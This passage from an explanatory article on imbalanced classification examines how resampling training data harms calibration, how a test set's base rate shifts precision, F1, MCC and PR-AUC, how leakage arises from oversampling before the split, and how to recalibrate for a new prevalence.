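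Compared with training on the original data, the median AUROC fell by 0.002 after random oversampling, 0.004 after undersampling and 0.01 after SMOTE. The median Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. If a model was well calibrated before resampling and ranks cases equally well afterwards, a rise of 0.080 means its probabilities are now off by about 0.28 (the square root of 0.080) in a typical case.

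The medians hide large differences between tasks. These are some of the Brier scores:

| Task and model | Rarer class | Original | Undersampled | Oversampled | SMOTE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Surviving sepsis, gradient boosting | 7.4% | 0.067 | 0.226 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | 0.089 | 0.212 | 0.201 | 0.198 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | 0.098 | 0.183 | 0.173 | 0.160 |
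| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | 0.027 | 0.184 | 0.162 | 0.043 |
| Low blood sugar in intensive care, random forest | 1.8% | 0.016 | 0.118 | 0.017 | 0.020 |

Undersampling seriously damaged calibration in all five rows, while oversampling did almost no damage in the last row. A likely reason is how finely the trees can divide the data. The random forest had 50 inputs, so its trees could isolate single cases, and copying a case that already has its own leaf changes little. The sepsis model used only age, sex and the number of earlier episodes. Thousands of patients share the same values, so the copies change the class proportions within each leaf.

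In the sepsis task, the positive class was survival, the common outcome, so balancing the classes led the models to underestimate the probability of survival. The calibration intercepts after resampling were 2.53 or 2.54, compared with 2.53 for the ideal model. The Brier scores were about 0.225, more than three times the 0.069 that would result from always predicting the survival rate.

The diabetes neural network's predictions also reflected nearly the whole shift. Its intercept was −1.83 after undersampling and −1.71 after oversampling, compared with −1.82 for an ideal model. The network probably couldn't fit its training labels perfectly, unlike those in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, because people with the same survey answers can differ in whether they have diabetes.

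Two of the baselines are poor evidence for or against resampling. The random forest for low blood sugar was badly calibrated even on the original data, with a slope of 0.11. In the cardiovascular death task, only about 3% of the patients died, but the logistic regression trained on "original" data had an intercept of −3.30 and a Brier score of 0.201. Those values are roughly what full balancing would produce, so the original training may already have included class weights or something similar. SMOTE had the best Brier score on this task, 0.176, but all four versions were far worse than predicting the base rate for everyone, which would score about 0.03.

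Andersen and colleagues tested only equal class sizes and didn't recalibrate any models. They suggest that a milder ratio, such as one positive to four negatives, might distort the probabilities less.

### SMOTE, undersampling and class weights side by side

Liu compared class weights with resampling, using random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets. The study is smaller and weaker than the two above. It also reports 8,000 rows for one dataset in one place and about 18,700 training samples for the same dataset in another.

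The overall average ECE was 0.052 on the original data, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 after SMOTE, 0.064 after random oversampling and 0.186 after undersampling. The undersampling average is high largely because of the dataset on which undersampling left about 50 training cases. Without that dataset, it falls to 0.13, still about twice the corresponding average of 0.063 on the original data, and the averages for class weights and SMOTE are almost identical, at 0.070 and 0.072.

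Liu also varied how many synthetic points SMOTE added for gradient boosting. The ECE rose steadily, from 0.082 with no synthetic points to 0.089 with equal classes, while the AUROC barely changed. Adding fewer points therefore helped calibration only slightly, since even full balancing raised the ECE by just 0.007.

Liu recommends class weights to people who need calibrated probabilities, arguing that altering the data harms calibration but reweighting the loss does not. The evidence for this is thin. Class weights and random oversampling had similar errors in these tree ensembles, and in a logistic regression, weighting a class by 99 distorts the probabilities as much as including 99 copies of each of its examples.

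Platt scaling reduced the ECE after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, reduced it to 0.025. Both are below the 0.052 for models trained on the original data, but Liu didn't recalibrate those models, and they might have improved as much. Liu set aside 30% of the training data for recalibration, but with Platt scaling, the AUROC after SMOTE fell from 0.867 to 0.848, slightly below the 0.850 without resampling.

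### Why research on SMOTE rarely noticed

In a November 2026 review, Intharah and colleagues examined 71 empirical studies, nearly all of which propose new methods for imbalanced data. None reported a measure of calibration, though one used the Brier score inside its algorithm to judge how hard an example was to classify. The reviewers also read 110 published applications of SMOTE in full, and two of these assessed calibration.

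The most popular measure, used in 41 of the 71 studies, was the G-mean, the square root of the product of the TPR and the specificity. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve of the same width, the G-mean is highest when the threshold lies midway between the two averages, which is also where a threshold of 0.5 falls for a model trained on balanced classes. A resampling method can therefore have a much better G-mean than no resampling without separating the classes any better.

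Intharah and colleagues ran their own benchmark, combining 106 datasets with six learning algorithms to give 636 comparisons between SMOTE and no resampling:

| Measure | Comparisons in which SMOTE was better |
|---|---:|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| AUROC | 49.7% |
| AUPRC | 34.3% |

SMOTE made the Brier score worse in 470 of the 636 comparisons (74%). With random forests and gradient boosting, the median loss was only 0.002 to 0.003, far smaller than most of the losses Andersen and colleagues measured. This is consistent with Liu's finding that SMOTE often does limited damage to tree ensembles.

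Newer models don't seem to benefit from SMOTE either. When Intharah and colleagues ran TabPFN-3.5 on 38 tasks, SMOTE lowered its AUROC by a median of 0.017 and raised its Brier score by 0.012.

### Whether to rebalance the training data

Resampling finds more of the rare cases at a fixed threshold of 0.5, which is the most common argument for using it. The ovarian cancer data show that a lower threshold can achieve the same without distorting the probabilities. The benchmark by Intharah and colleagues supports this on a larger scale. They chose the threshold with the best G-mean on the training data and applied it to models trained without resampling. Compared with SMOTE at the default threshold, this raised the median G-mean by 0.039 for random forests and 0.040 for gradient boosting. The comparison slightly favors threshold tuning because the SMOTE models kept the default threshold, but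 people usually use SMOTE that way.

Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, argue that models that overestimate risk after resampling could still be useful where a hospital only needs to tell low-risk patients from high-risk ones. Their models predicted whether each of 7,570 urology patients would return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days, which 10% did. The resampled models overestimated this risk, but with a random forest, SMOTE raised recall from 0.08 to 0.88 and AUROC from 0.82 to 0.93.

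That argument is sound in principle, since sorting patients into two groups requires only a good ranking and a suitable threshold. But the improvement in ranking is probably not real. Although Welvaars and colleagues set aside an untouched test set, their scores seem to come from cross-validation on the resampled data. After undersampling, their logistic regression had a recall of 0.66, a precision of 0.70 and an AUROC of 0.77. If 10% of the patients were positive, that recall and precision would imply an FPR of about 3%, and a model that good would normally have an AUROC above 0.8. If half were positive, as in balanced data, the FPR would be 28%, which fits an AUROC of 0.77.

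Cross-validation on resampled data would also explain why the random forest improved so much with SMOTE, because synthetic patients in the scoring data would lie close to patients the model had trained on. Undersampling creates no synthetic patients, and it raised the random forest's AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.83. The Brier scores mostly got worse, although the paper's abstract calls the change a significant decrease without making clear that lower is better. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.77 with or without SMOTE, so the hospital could have kept the original model and lowered its threshold.

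A better argument for resampling is that it sometimes improves the ranking, which moving the threshold can't do. It did so for the support vector machine in Carriero and colleagues' simulations. The AUROC of the random forest for low blood sugar also rose from 0.88 to 0.91 after undersampling, though its AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19. Intharah and colleagues describe a benchmark of 104 datasets by Kovács (2019), in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for single decision trees.

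These gains are substantial but come mostly from algorithms that handle rare classes poorly. Kovács didn't include a strong ensemble of trees. When Intharah and colleagues tested random forests and gradient boosting, SMOTE made no significant difference to the AUROC. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) likewise found that balancing helps weak algorithms but not strong ones. Someone who sees a large gain from resampling should therefore try a better algorithm on the original data before accepting the side effects of resampling.

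Undersampling also makes training faster. Balancing the low blood sugar dataset would remove about 96% of its 3.66 million readings. This is a good reason to undersample when computing time is limited, particularly if there are tens of thousands of positives, as there are here. The analyst can keep several negatives per positive to lose less information, and then recalibrate on data with the original class mix.

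Studies disagree about whether resampling harms calibration. Intharah and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed for studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Of the 14 they found, nine reported worse calibration with oversampling, four reported no harm and one had mixed results. Some disagreement is to be expected because oversampling has little effect on certain ensembles of trees. But the larger comparisons support the findings of Andersen and colleagues. Yang and colleagues (2024) developed 1,566 models on four health databases and found that random resampling led to overestimated risks and generally didn't improve the AUROC. Roesler and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 1.8 million surgical patients, and the model trained on the natural class mix also had the highest net benefit.

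When people will use a model's probabilities, the sensible default is to train on the original class mix and choose the threshold separately. Resampling is worth trying when the ranking is poor or the dataset is too large to train on, but the gain has to appear on unresampled test data and against a strong algorithm with a tuned threshold. The case against resampling is less settled for problems with more than two classes. R. Liu and Luo (2026) compared more than 40 methods on 57 datasets and found resampling more competitive on these problems than on two-class ones.

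## How the class mix of a test set changes accuracy, precision and rankings

Resampling the test data changes a model's measured performance but not the model itself. If the selection is random within each class, the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) stay the same on average. Accuracy, precision and most other measures can then be calculated from these two rates and the base rate. The same calculation works for deployment, using the base rate there, if the two rates still hold.

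### Accuracy and precision as functions of the base rate

In a population with base rate π, true positives make up a share π·TPR of all cases, and false positives make up a share (1 − π)·FPR. Hence

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR})$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The bank's fraud detector has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. At four base rates, the formulas give:

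| Base rate | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.486 | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| 1% | 0.154 | 0.949 | 0.990 |
| 0.1% | 0.018 | 0.950 | 0.999 |

As fraud becomes rarer, the detector's flags go from almost always right to almost always wrong, while its accuracy slightly improves.

Precision is easier to follow in odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

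This is Bayes' rule again, with a flag as the evidence. The bank's ratio of TPR to FPR is 18, so a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 18. The odds rise from 1/99 to 18/99, or about two correct flags for every eleven wrong ones. To restore a precision of 0.947 at this base rate with the same TPR, the bank would need an FPR 99 times lower, about 0.0005.

A reader can use the same rule to convert a published precision to a new base rate without knowing the TPR or FPR. Multiplying the odds of the published precision by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old gives the odds of the new precision. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, give an equivalent formula that reweights the counts of true and false positives.

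Accuracy changes linearly with the share of positives in the test set, as Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind your prevalence!*, a paper on models that predict the toxicity and other properties of chemicals. It equals the specificity when there are no positives and the TPR when every case is positive. The bank's accuracy rises as fraud becomes rarer only because its specificity, 0.95, is higher than its TPR. A detector with these two values swapped would become less accurate as fraud became rarer.

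The last column of the table shows that a classifier can have high accuracy and still make more errors than flagging nothing would. For the bank, this happens at base rates of 5% and below. A classifier is more accurate than flagging nothing only if it catches more positives than it raises false alarms, which means its precision must be above one half. Brabec and Machlica report finding several papers whose proposed method was less accurate than always predicting the common class. They also cite a review of 517 papers on imbalanced classification, 201 of which used accuracy to evaluate their methods.

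### Which measures move and which do not

F1 combines precision with TPR, so it moves too. Williams derives a formula that, for F1, becomes

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TPR}}{1 + \text{TPR} + \text{FPR}\,(1-\pi)/\pi}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the true and predicted labels, and runs from −1 to 1. Researchers often recommend it for imbalanced data, but it also depends on the base rate. If q = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR is the share of cases that the classifier flags, the coefficient equals

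$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}$$

For the bank's detector, the results are:

| Measure | 50% positive | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 |

The Matthews correlation can fall even when a model improves on both classes. Guesné and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on 2,000 chemicals, 60% of them positive. The model has a TPR of 0.68, a specificity of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.520. The developers then restrict it to the 1,000 chemicals it is suited to classify. Its TPR rises to 0.71 and its specificity to 0.89, but the correlation falls to 0.377 because 90% of the remaining chemicals are positive.

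The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on the base rate, since precision falls at every level of TPR when positives become rarer. Random scores give an area of about π, the base rate, so an area of 0.3 is poor on balanced data but good when 1% of cases are positive. Williams tested whether the precision formula predicts how the whole curve moves. He trained a logistic regression on simulated data, measured its curve on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, and used the formula to rescale the curve to one positive per ten negatives. The rescaled curve closely matched the one measured on 500 positives and 5,000 negatives.

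Changing the class mix doesn't change TPR or FPR, because each is calculated from a single class. It also doesn't change measures built only from them, such as balanced accuracy, the ROC curve and AUROC. Real test sets are finite, so a different random draw still changes all of these a little.

A measure that doesn't change with the class mix is useful for comparing results across datasets, but it can't show how well a classifier will do at a particular base rate. Guesné and colleagues show that balanced accuracy is the accuracy at a base rate of 50%. The bank's detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.925 whether 95% or 2% of its flags are right.

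### How two classifiers swap places

In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) show that changing only the base rate can reverse which of two classifiers scores higher on F1 or precision-recall area. A resampled test set can therefore be misleading even when it is used only to choose between classifiers.

Suppose the bank can also buy a more cautious detector, with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.005. By the formula above, the F1 scores are:

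| Base rate | Original detector | Cautious detector |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.57 |

The F1 ranking of the two detectors reverses at a base rate of about 8%. The original detector finds more fraud, which gives it the higher F1 when fraud is common. But its FPR is ten times higher, so its F1 falls below the cautious detector's as the share of genuine payments grows. The accuracy ranking also reverses, at a base rate of about 13%. The precision ranking doesn't, because at any given base rate precision depends only on the ratio of TPR to FPR, and the cautious detector has the higher ratio.

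Rankings by area under the precision-recall curve can also reverse, which is more surprising because the area covers every threshold. Brabec and colleagues plot an example in which the ranking differs between base rates of 10% and 0.1%. At low base rates, precision is close to zero except where the FPR is tiny, so the area depends almost entirely on how many positives a classifier finds before its first false positives.

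The effect is easy to reproduce with two invented detectors, C and D, that produce only three levels of score. Each has a strict threshold at which it finds half of the frauds and a loose threshold at which it finds all of them:

| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---:|---:|
| FPR at the strict threshold | 0.1% | 1% |
| FPR at the loose threshold | 50% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Precision-recall area, 50% fraud | 0.83 | 0.94 |
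| Precision-recall area, 1% fraud | 0.43 | 0.21 |

On a balanced test set, D has the larger area under both curves. When 1% of payments are fraudulent, C has twice D's precision-recall area, because 83% of the payments C flags at a strict threshold are fraudulent, compared with 34% for D.

Brabec and colleagues warn that researchers could exploit such reversals by choosing a base rate at which their own method wins. They suggest plotting F1 and precision-recall area against the base rate instead of giving a single value. Both can be calculated for any base rate from the TPR and FPR, without new test sets. They advise against deleting test cases to reach a target base rate, because a smaller test set makes the estimates noisier.

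### AUROC or precision-recall area

Many researchers still recommend the area under the precision-recall curve over AUROC when classes are imbalanced. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, warns that AUROC can be misleading under severe imbalance, because a low false positive rate can still mean many false positives. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for imbalanced data, argues that the more numerous normal cases may dominate AUROC.

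McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that imbalance alone is no reason to prefer the precision-recall area. They start by writing the two measures in the same form. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive, and let F(t) be the share of all cases that score above t. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right]$$

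$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve both use each positive's score as a threshold and average the proportion of false positives above it. AUROC divides the number of false positives by the number of negatives, whereas the precision-recall area divides it by the number of cases flagged. A false positive therefore affects the precision-recall area more at a high threshold, where the classifier flags few cases.

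AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve therefore weight improvements differently when models are compared. Suppose a classifier ranks ten payments and the two frauds come second and sixth. Moving either fraud up one place corrects one wrongly ordered pair and raises AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75. The precision-recall area starts at 0.42. It rises to 0.67 if the top fraud moves from second to first, but only to 0.45 if the other moves from sixth to fifth. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting any wrongly ordered adjacent pair improves AUROC by the same amount, while the precision-recall area improves more when the pair's scores are higher.

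The choice between AUROC and the precision-recall area should therefore depend on which errors matter. The precision-recall area suits a laboratory that will run costly experiments on only the most promising molecules. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for early cancer screening, where the worst error is giving a cancer a low score, and for comparing models when no particular use is in mind.

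They also argue that the area under the precision-recall curve can be unfair to groups with a low base rate. High scores come mostly from the group with more positives, so improvements there raise the area most. In simulations of two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting models by this area mainly helped the first group, and in one version it made the ranking within the second group worse. The evidence from four public datasets is weaker. Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but the tendency to favour the group with more positives grew with the difference in base rates.

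The belief seems to have spread partly by repetition. McDermott and colleagues searched over 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

AUROC can still be the wrong choice for a rare-event detector. Brabec and Machlica give the example of network security, where attacks can be rarer than one in a thousand and only FPRs up to 0.0001 are tolerable, so 99.99% of the area under the ROC curve comes from thresholds that nobody would use. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) also rejects AUROC, because its method aims to limit the share of false positives among detections. This reason fits McDermott and colleagues' account because it concerns what the user needs.

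Rare positives and overworked investigators often occur together, which may be why the popular rule frequently leads to a sensible choice. But a hospital screening for a rare cancer has equally imbalanced classes and may care most about the cases it misses. When the use is known, a more direct measure is usually better than either area. If the bank's staff can investigate 100 payments a day, the bank should measure how many of the 100 highest-scoring payments are fraudulent. It should measure both this number and the precision-recall area at the deployment base rate. Detector C also looks worse than D by precision-recall area on a balanced test.

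### Internal waves: a balanced test and a live service

The satellite service that searches for internal waves shows what a balanced test can hide. Experts check the classifier's detections, so false alarms waste their time. The service's earlier paper, *Choosing an operational inference pipeline for internal solitary wave detection* (2026), compared two candidate systems on a balanced test. A large pretrained model had an F1 of 96.3%, and a small network that ran 132 times faster had 95.0%. The service chose the small type of network for its speed.

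In September 2026, a referee asked whether the test set's class balance reflected real conditions. The developers replied that both systems had faced the same test, so the choice still stood. This defends the speed comparison well, but the loss of accuracy may have been larger than it looked. If each system's precision and TPR both equalled its F1, then at a base rate of 5% their precisions would be about 0.58 and 0.50, so a gap of about one percentage point on the balanced test would grow to more than seven.

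Pinelo and colleagues then examined the classifier in use, an even smaller network. Its precision fell from 0.794 with equal classes to 0.192 in operation, although the threshold was the same and the TPR was 0.96 both times.

The formula accounts for nearly all of this fall. A precision of 0.794 on balanced data corresponds to odds of 3.85, which implies an FPR of about 0.25. At a base rate of one in twenty, the odds are divided by 19, which gives odds of 0.203 and a precision of 0.17. The observed precision of 0.192 would correspond to a base rate of 5.8%, which is compatible with a rough estimate of one in twenty.

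However, this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Pinelo and colleagues calculated the balanced figure by reweighting the reviewed images to equal classes. Both precisions therefore come from essentially the same images. The comparison shows how much the class mix matters, but it doesn't test whether the error rates from one set of images carry over to another.

The classifier wrongly flagged 26,472 images without waves at its default threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.80 removed 77% of these false alarms and increased precision to 0.464, but lowered the TPR to 0.818. Increasing precision without losing more TPR required a better ranking of the images. Training on a wider variety of wave-free images raised precision by 0.045 at a fixed TPR of 0.80, but moving the training base rate toward the operational one did not help. A wider network and a different way of summarising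 each image brought further gains.

Pinelo and colleagues propose reporting three figures for every operational classifier: its performance on a balanced test, on a test set with the estimated operational base rate, and in actual use. For the old and new classifiers, the figures are:

| | Balanced test | Test at 5% base rate | Actual use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old classifier: precision | 0.794 | – | 0.192 |
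| Old classifier: TPR | 0.964 | – | 0.963 |
| New classifier: precision | 0.996 | 0.927 | 0.794 |
| New classifier: TPR | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.669 |

The method separates the effect of the base rate from other causes of a disappointing result. The first two figures for the new classifier use the same error rates, so the fall from 0.996 to 0.927 comes from the base rate alone. The further fall to 0.794 must have other causes.

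The middle figure was also a real prediction. It came from 1,537 images with waves and 29,203 without, which the developers had held out and scored only once, at a threshold chosen beforehand. The new classifier then ran in the live service from 22 July to 28 August 2026, and experts reviewed 41,906 images. Its precision was far higher than the old classifier's but well below the prediction.

An early sign of this had appeared in images reviewed about ten days after the developers fixed the test data. The FPR on those images was 0.010 instead of 0.0034, which lowered the precision at a 5% base rate to 0.810. The AUROC barely changed, at 0.987 compared with 0.993, so checking the ranking alone would not have revealed the problem.

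The fall in live performance is hard to measure because the service's review queue favours images with high scores. Waves made up 19% of the reviewed images in the live period. A higher base rate and a preference for confident detections should both raise the measured precision, so the shortfall is probably real, and the precision over all detections may be even lower. The formula can't convert 0.794 to a 5% base rate because it assumes that selection is random within each class. The AUROC in the live period was 0.933, which Pinelo and colleagues interpret as poorer discrimination on live data. The queue could also have caused some of that fall if the experts saw few images that were obviously free of waves.

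### Oversampling before the split

Oversampling before splitting the data does more damage than changing the test base rate, because it puts copies or near-copies of the same cases in both the training and test sets. If the bank copies each fraud 98 times and then sets aside a random 20% of the data for testing, almost every fraud in the test set also appears in the training data, so a model can score well by memorising the frauds.

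SMOTE causes the same problem less visibly. Some synthetic training cases are interpolated using a real case in the test set, and some synthetic test cases are interpolated between real cases in the training data.

Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, demonstrated the effect on data whose features and labels were unrelated. They generated 10,000 random points with five features and labelled a random 10% of them positive. A valid test should give an AUROC of about 0.5. The AUROC was 0.49 without SMOTE, 0.48 with SMOTE applied after the split, and 0.95 with SMOTE applied before the split. Since the base rate doesn't affect AUROC, the whole increase must come from the synthetic points. Balancing this dataset requires 8,000 of them, so about nine in ten positives in the test set would be synthetic.

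Vandewiele and colleagues had become suspicious of research that predicts preterm birth from electrical signals of the uterus. A public dataset has 300 recordings, one per pregnancy, of which 38 ended in preterm birth. Many studies reported near-perfect predictions from it, but the problem is far from solved in practice. They identified 11 studies that seemed to have oversampled before splitting the data, and rebuilt their methods as closely as the descriptions allowed. Six of the seven that reported an AUROC appear below. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that adds more points where positives are surrounded by negatives.

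| Model and oversampling method | Published AUROC | Rebuilt, oversampled before the split | Rebuilt, oversampled after the split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

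Across all 11 methods, the AUROC with oversampling after the split was between 0.47 and 0.62. Trying 19 oversampling methods and tuning their settings raised the best result only to 0.65. Oversampling correctly gave a higher AUROC than no oversampling in every case, by 0.02 to 0.11, but with only 38 preterm births these differences are uncertain. The rebuilt versions may differ from the originals in details, but such details are unlikely to turn an AUROC of about 0.5 into one above 0.9.

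Leakage and a changed class mix are easy to confuse when a measure depends on the base rate. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026) studied a dataset of 7,043 telephone customers, 27% of whom had cancelled their contracts. Averaged over ten learning algorithms, applying SMOTE before the split raised F1 by 13.1 percentage points compared with a clean procedure. Applying class weights before the split caused no such rise. Roy attributes the difference to how SMOTE constructs its points, and found that about 36% of the synthetic training points were interpolated from at least one test case. This share is expected when 20% of the data go into the test set, since the chance that at least one of a point's two parents lands there is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36.

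The leakage is real, but it may not explain the higher F1. Splitting a dataset after balancing it with SMOTE also raises the share of positives in the test set from 27% to 50%, while class weights leave it unchanged. For a classifier with a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25, this change alone would raise F1 from 0.61 to 0.75. Comparing AUROCs, or scoring both models on the same unresampled customers, would separate the two effects.

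Readers can sometimes detect a resampled test set from the published scores. The accuracy formula implies that

$$\pi = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{specificity}}{\text{TPR} - \text{specificity}}$$

Suppose a study of the preterm birth data reports a TPR of 0.98, a specificity of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.94. The test set must have been half positive, because at the original base rate of 13% the accuracy would be 0.91. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, turned this reasoning into software that searches for whole numbers of true positives and true negatives that could produce all the reported scores after rounding. If there are none, either the scores or the description of the test must be wrong. The method can't detect leakage in a study that oversamples before splitting but scores only the real cases,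 because the test set then has the expected base rate.

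## Calibration error under a changed base rate and how it is corrected

Resampling a test set also changes how well calibrated a model appears to be. Suppose a detector outputs only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2. It gives 0.8 to 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, and 0.2 to the rest. When half the cases are positive, the detector is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the cases that score 0.8 are positive and 20% of those that score 0.2 are positive.

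Now an analyst deletes positives at random until they make up 10% of the test set. Out of every 1,000 remaining cases, 100 are positive:

| Score | Positives | Negatives | Observed share of positives | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 80 | 180 | 0.308 | 0.492 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 720 | 0.027 | 0.173 |

The expected calibration error (ECE), which weights each gap by its number of cases (260 and 740), rises from zero to 0.256. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 and the AUROC both remain 0.80. The Brier score also stays at 0.16, although predicting 10% for everyone would now give a better score of 0.09.

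The analyst could have worked out the new ECE without touching the test set. If a model is calibrated at base rate π and random resampling moves the base rate to π′, the observed shares all move in the same direction. The ECE is then just the distance between the average prediction and the new base rate, which works out as

$$\text{ECE} = |\pi-\pi'|\,\bigl(1-(\bar{s}_1-\bar{s}_0)\bigr)$$

where s̄<sub>1</sub> and s̄<sub>0</sub> are the average scores of positives and negatives. Here they are 0.68 and 0.32, and 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.256. The rise therefore reveals no new weakness in the model. It depends only on the base rate the analyst picked and on how far apart the model's scores put the two classes, which the original test had already measured.

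The error still affects anyone who uses the scores as probabilities in a population with 10% positives. If the model had overestimated risk to begin with, resampling could have lowered its ECE, because the model would look better calibrated on a test set with more positives.

The odds formula corrects the scores in the example exactly. Dividing all odds by 9 turns the scores into 0.308 and 0.027, which returns the ECE to zero and lowers the Brier score to 0.075. Both scores are now below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing, even though accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.90. Flagging nothing is the right decision if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is nine times as bad, the right threshold is 0.1, and the detector flags the same cases as it did before the correction.

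### Thirty medical imaging tasks

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) measured how a changed base rate affects the calibration of neural networks on 30 public medical imaging tasks, ranging from X-rays to endoscopy. Few researchers seem to worry about this effect, as only one of 53 papers published since 2020 that used any of the datasets for these tasks mentioned recalibration.

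Each network was trained with balanced sampling, and 30% of the data was set aside to represent deployment data. This 30% was then subsampled so that the most common class was between 1 and 10 times as frequent as the rarest. With two classes, a ratio of 10 gives the rarer class a base rate of about 9%.

Calibration error generally grew with the ratio. Temperature scaling, probably the most popular method of recalibrating neural networks, did not solve the problem. For a two-class model, it divides every log-odds by one number, the temperature, so it can only pull all predictions towards 0.5 or push them all away from it. Correcting for a new base rate requires moving them all in the same direction. In the two-score example, temperature scaling would change nothing even if fitted to labelled cases from the 10% population, because the scores still favour the right class 80% of the time and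 the best temperature is therefore 1.

Godau and colleagues therefore made two changes. They added a constant b for each class, and they weighted every calibration example by the ratio of its class's share in deployment to its share in the calibration data. With two classes, the correction is

$$\text{new log-odds} = \frac{\text{old log-odds}}{t} + b$$

which is Platt scaling fitted to weighted examples. In the two-score example the weights are 0.2 for positives and 1.8 for negatives, and the fit gives t = 1 and b = −ln 9, the same as the odds formula. For a real network, the fit can correct overconfidence in the same step. It needs labelled development data and an estimate of the deployment base rate, but no labelled images from the new site.

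Of the options tested, only this weighted version kept the calibration error close to zero at every ratio. It still worked when the assumed base rates contained random errors.

They judged decisions partly by expected cost, the average cost of a classifier's errors per case. With two classes it is

$$\text{EC} = \pi'\,c_{\text{miss}}\,(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-\pi')\,c_{\text{alarm}}\,\text{FPR}$$

where the two c's are the costs of a miss and of a false alarm. Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank £500 and a false alarm £5. At a base rate of 1%, its original detector, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, costs about £0.75 per payment. The more cautious detector it could buy, with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.005, costs about £2.02. Yet the cautious one has more than twice the F1, because F1 takes no account of what the errors cost.

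Another advantage of expected cost is that the costs alone determine the best threshold, provided the probabilities are calibrated. For the bank, this threshold is 5/505, or about 1%. Godau and colleagues set both costs to 1, which makes expected cost equal to the error rate. On the 24 two-class tasks, recalibrating and then choosing the more probable class lowered the error rate by an average of 25% compared with using the raw predictions.

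Thresholds tuned on the balanced development data did not transfer. Suppose, for example, that the bank's two detectors are one model at two thresholds. The looser threshold has the higher F1 on balanced data, but the stricter one has the higher F1 when 1% of payments are fraudulent.

Performance scores also did not transfer from the development data to the deployment data. Without recalibration, F1 differed by up to 0.46 between the two, and the Matthews correlation by up to 0.32. Accuracy differed by up to 0.18 without recalibration and up to 0.41 with it. The two-score example shows a similar gap after correction, with an accuracy of 0.90 in the population with a 10% base rate it was corrected for and 0.50 on balanced data, so the larger difference is not in itself an argument against recalibration. Expected cost, calculated with the deployment base rate, gave reliable forecasts throughout.

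All of these shifts came from subsampling within each class, though, so label shift was guaranteed. Theory already implies that the weighted correction and expected cost should work under label shift. The experiment shows that they also work with finite data and imperfect networks, but it can't show that they would work at a hospital with different scanners and patients. Godau and colleagues therefore make validation on real data from the new site the last step of their workflow.

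### Correcting for a known base rate

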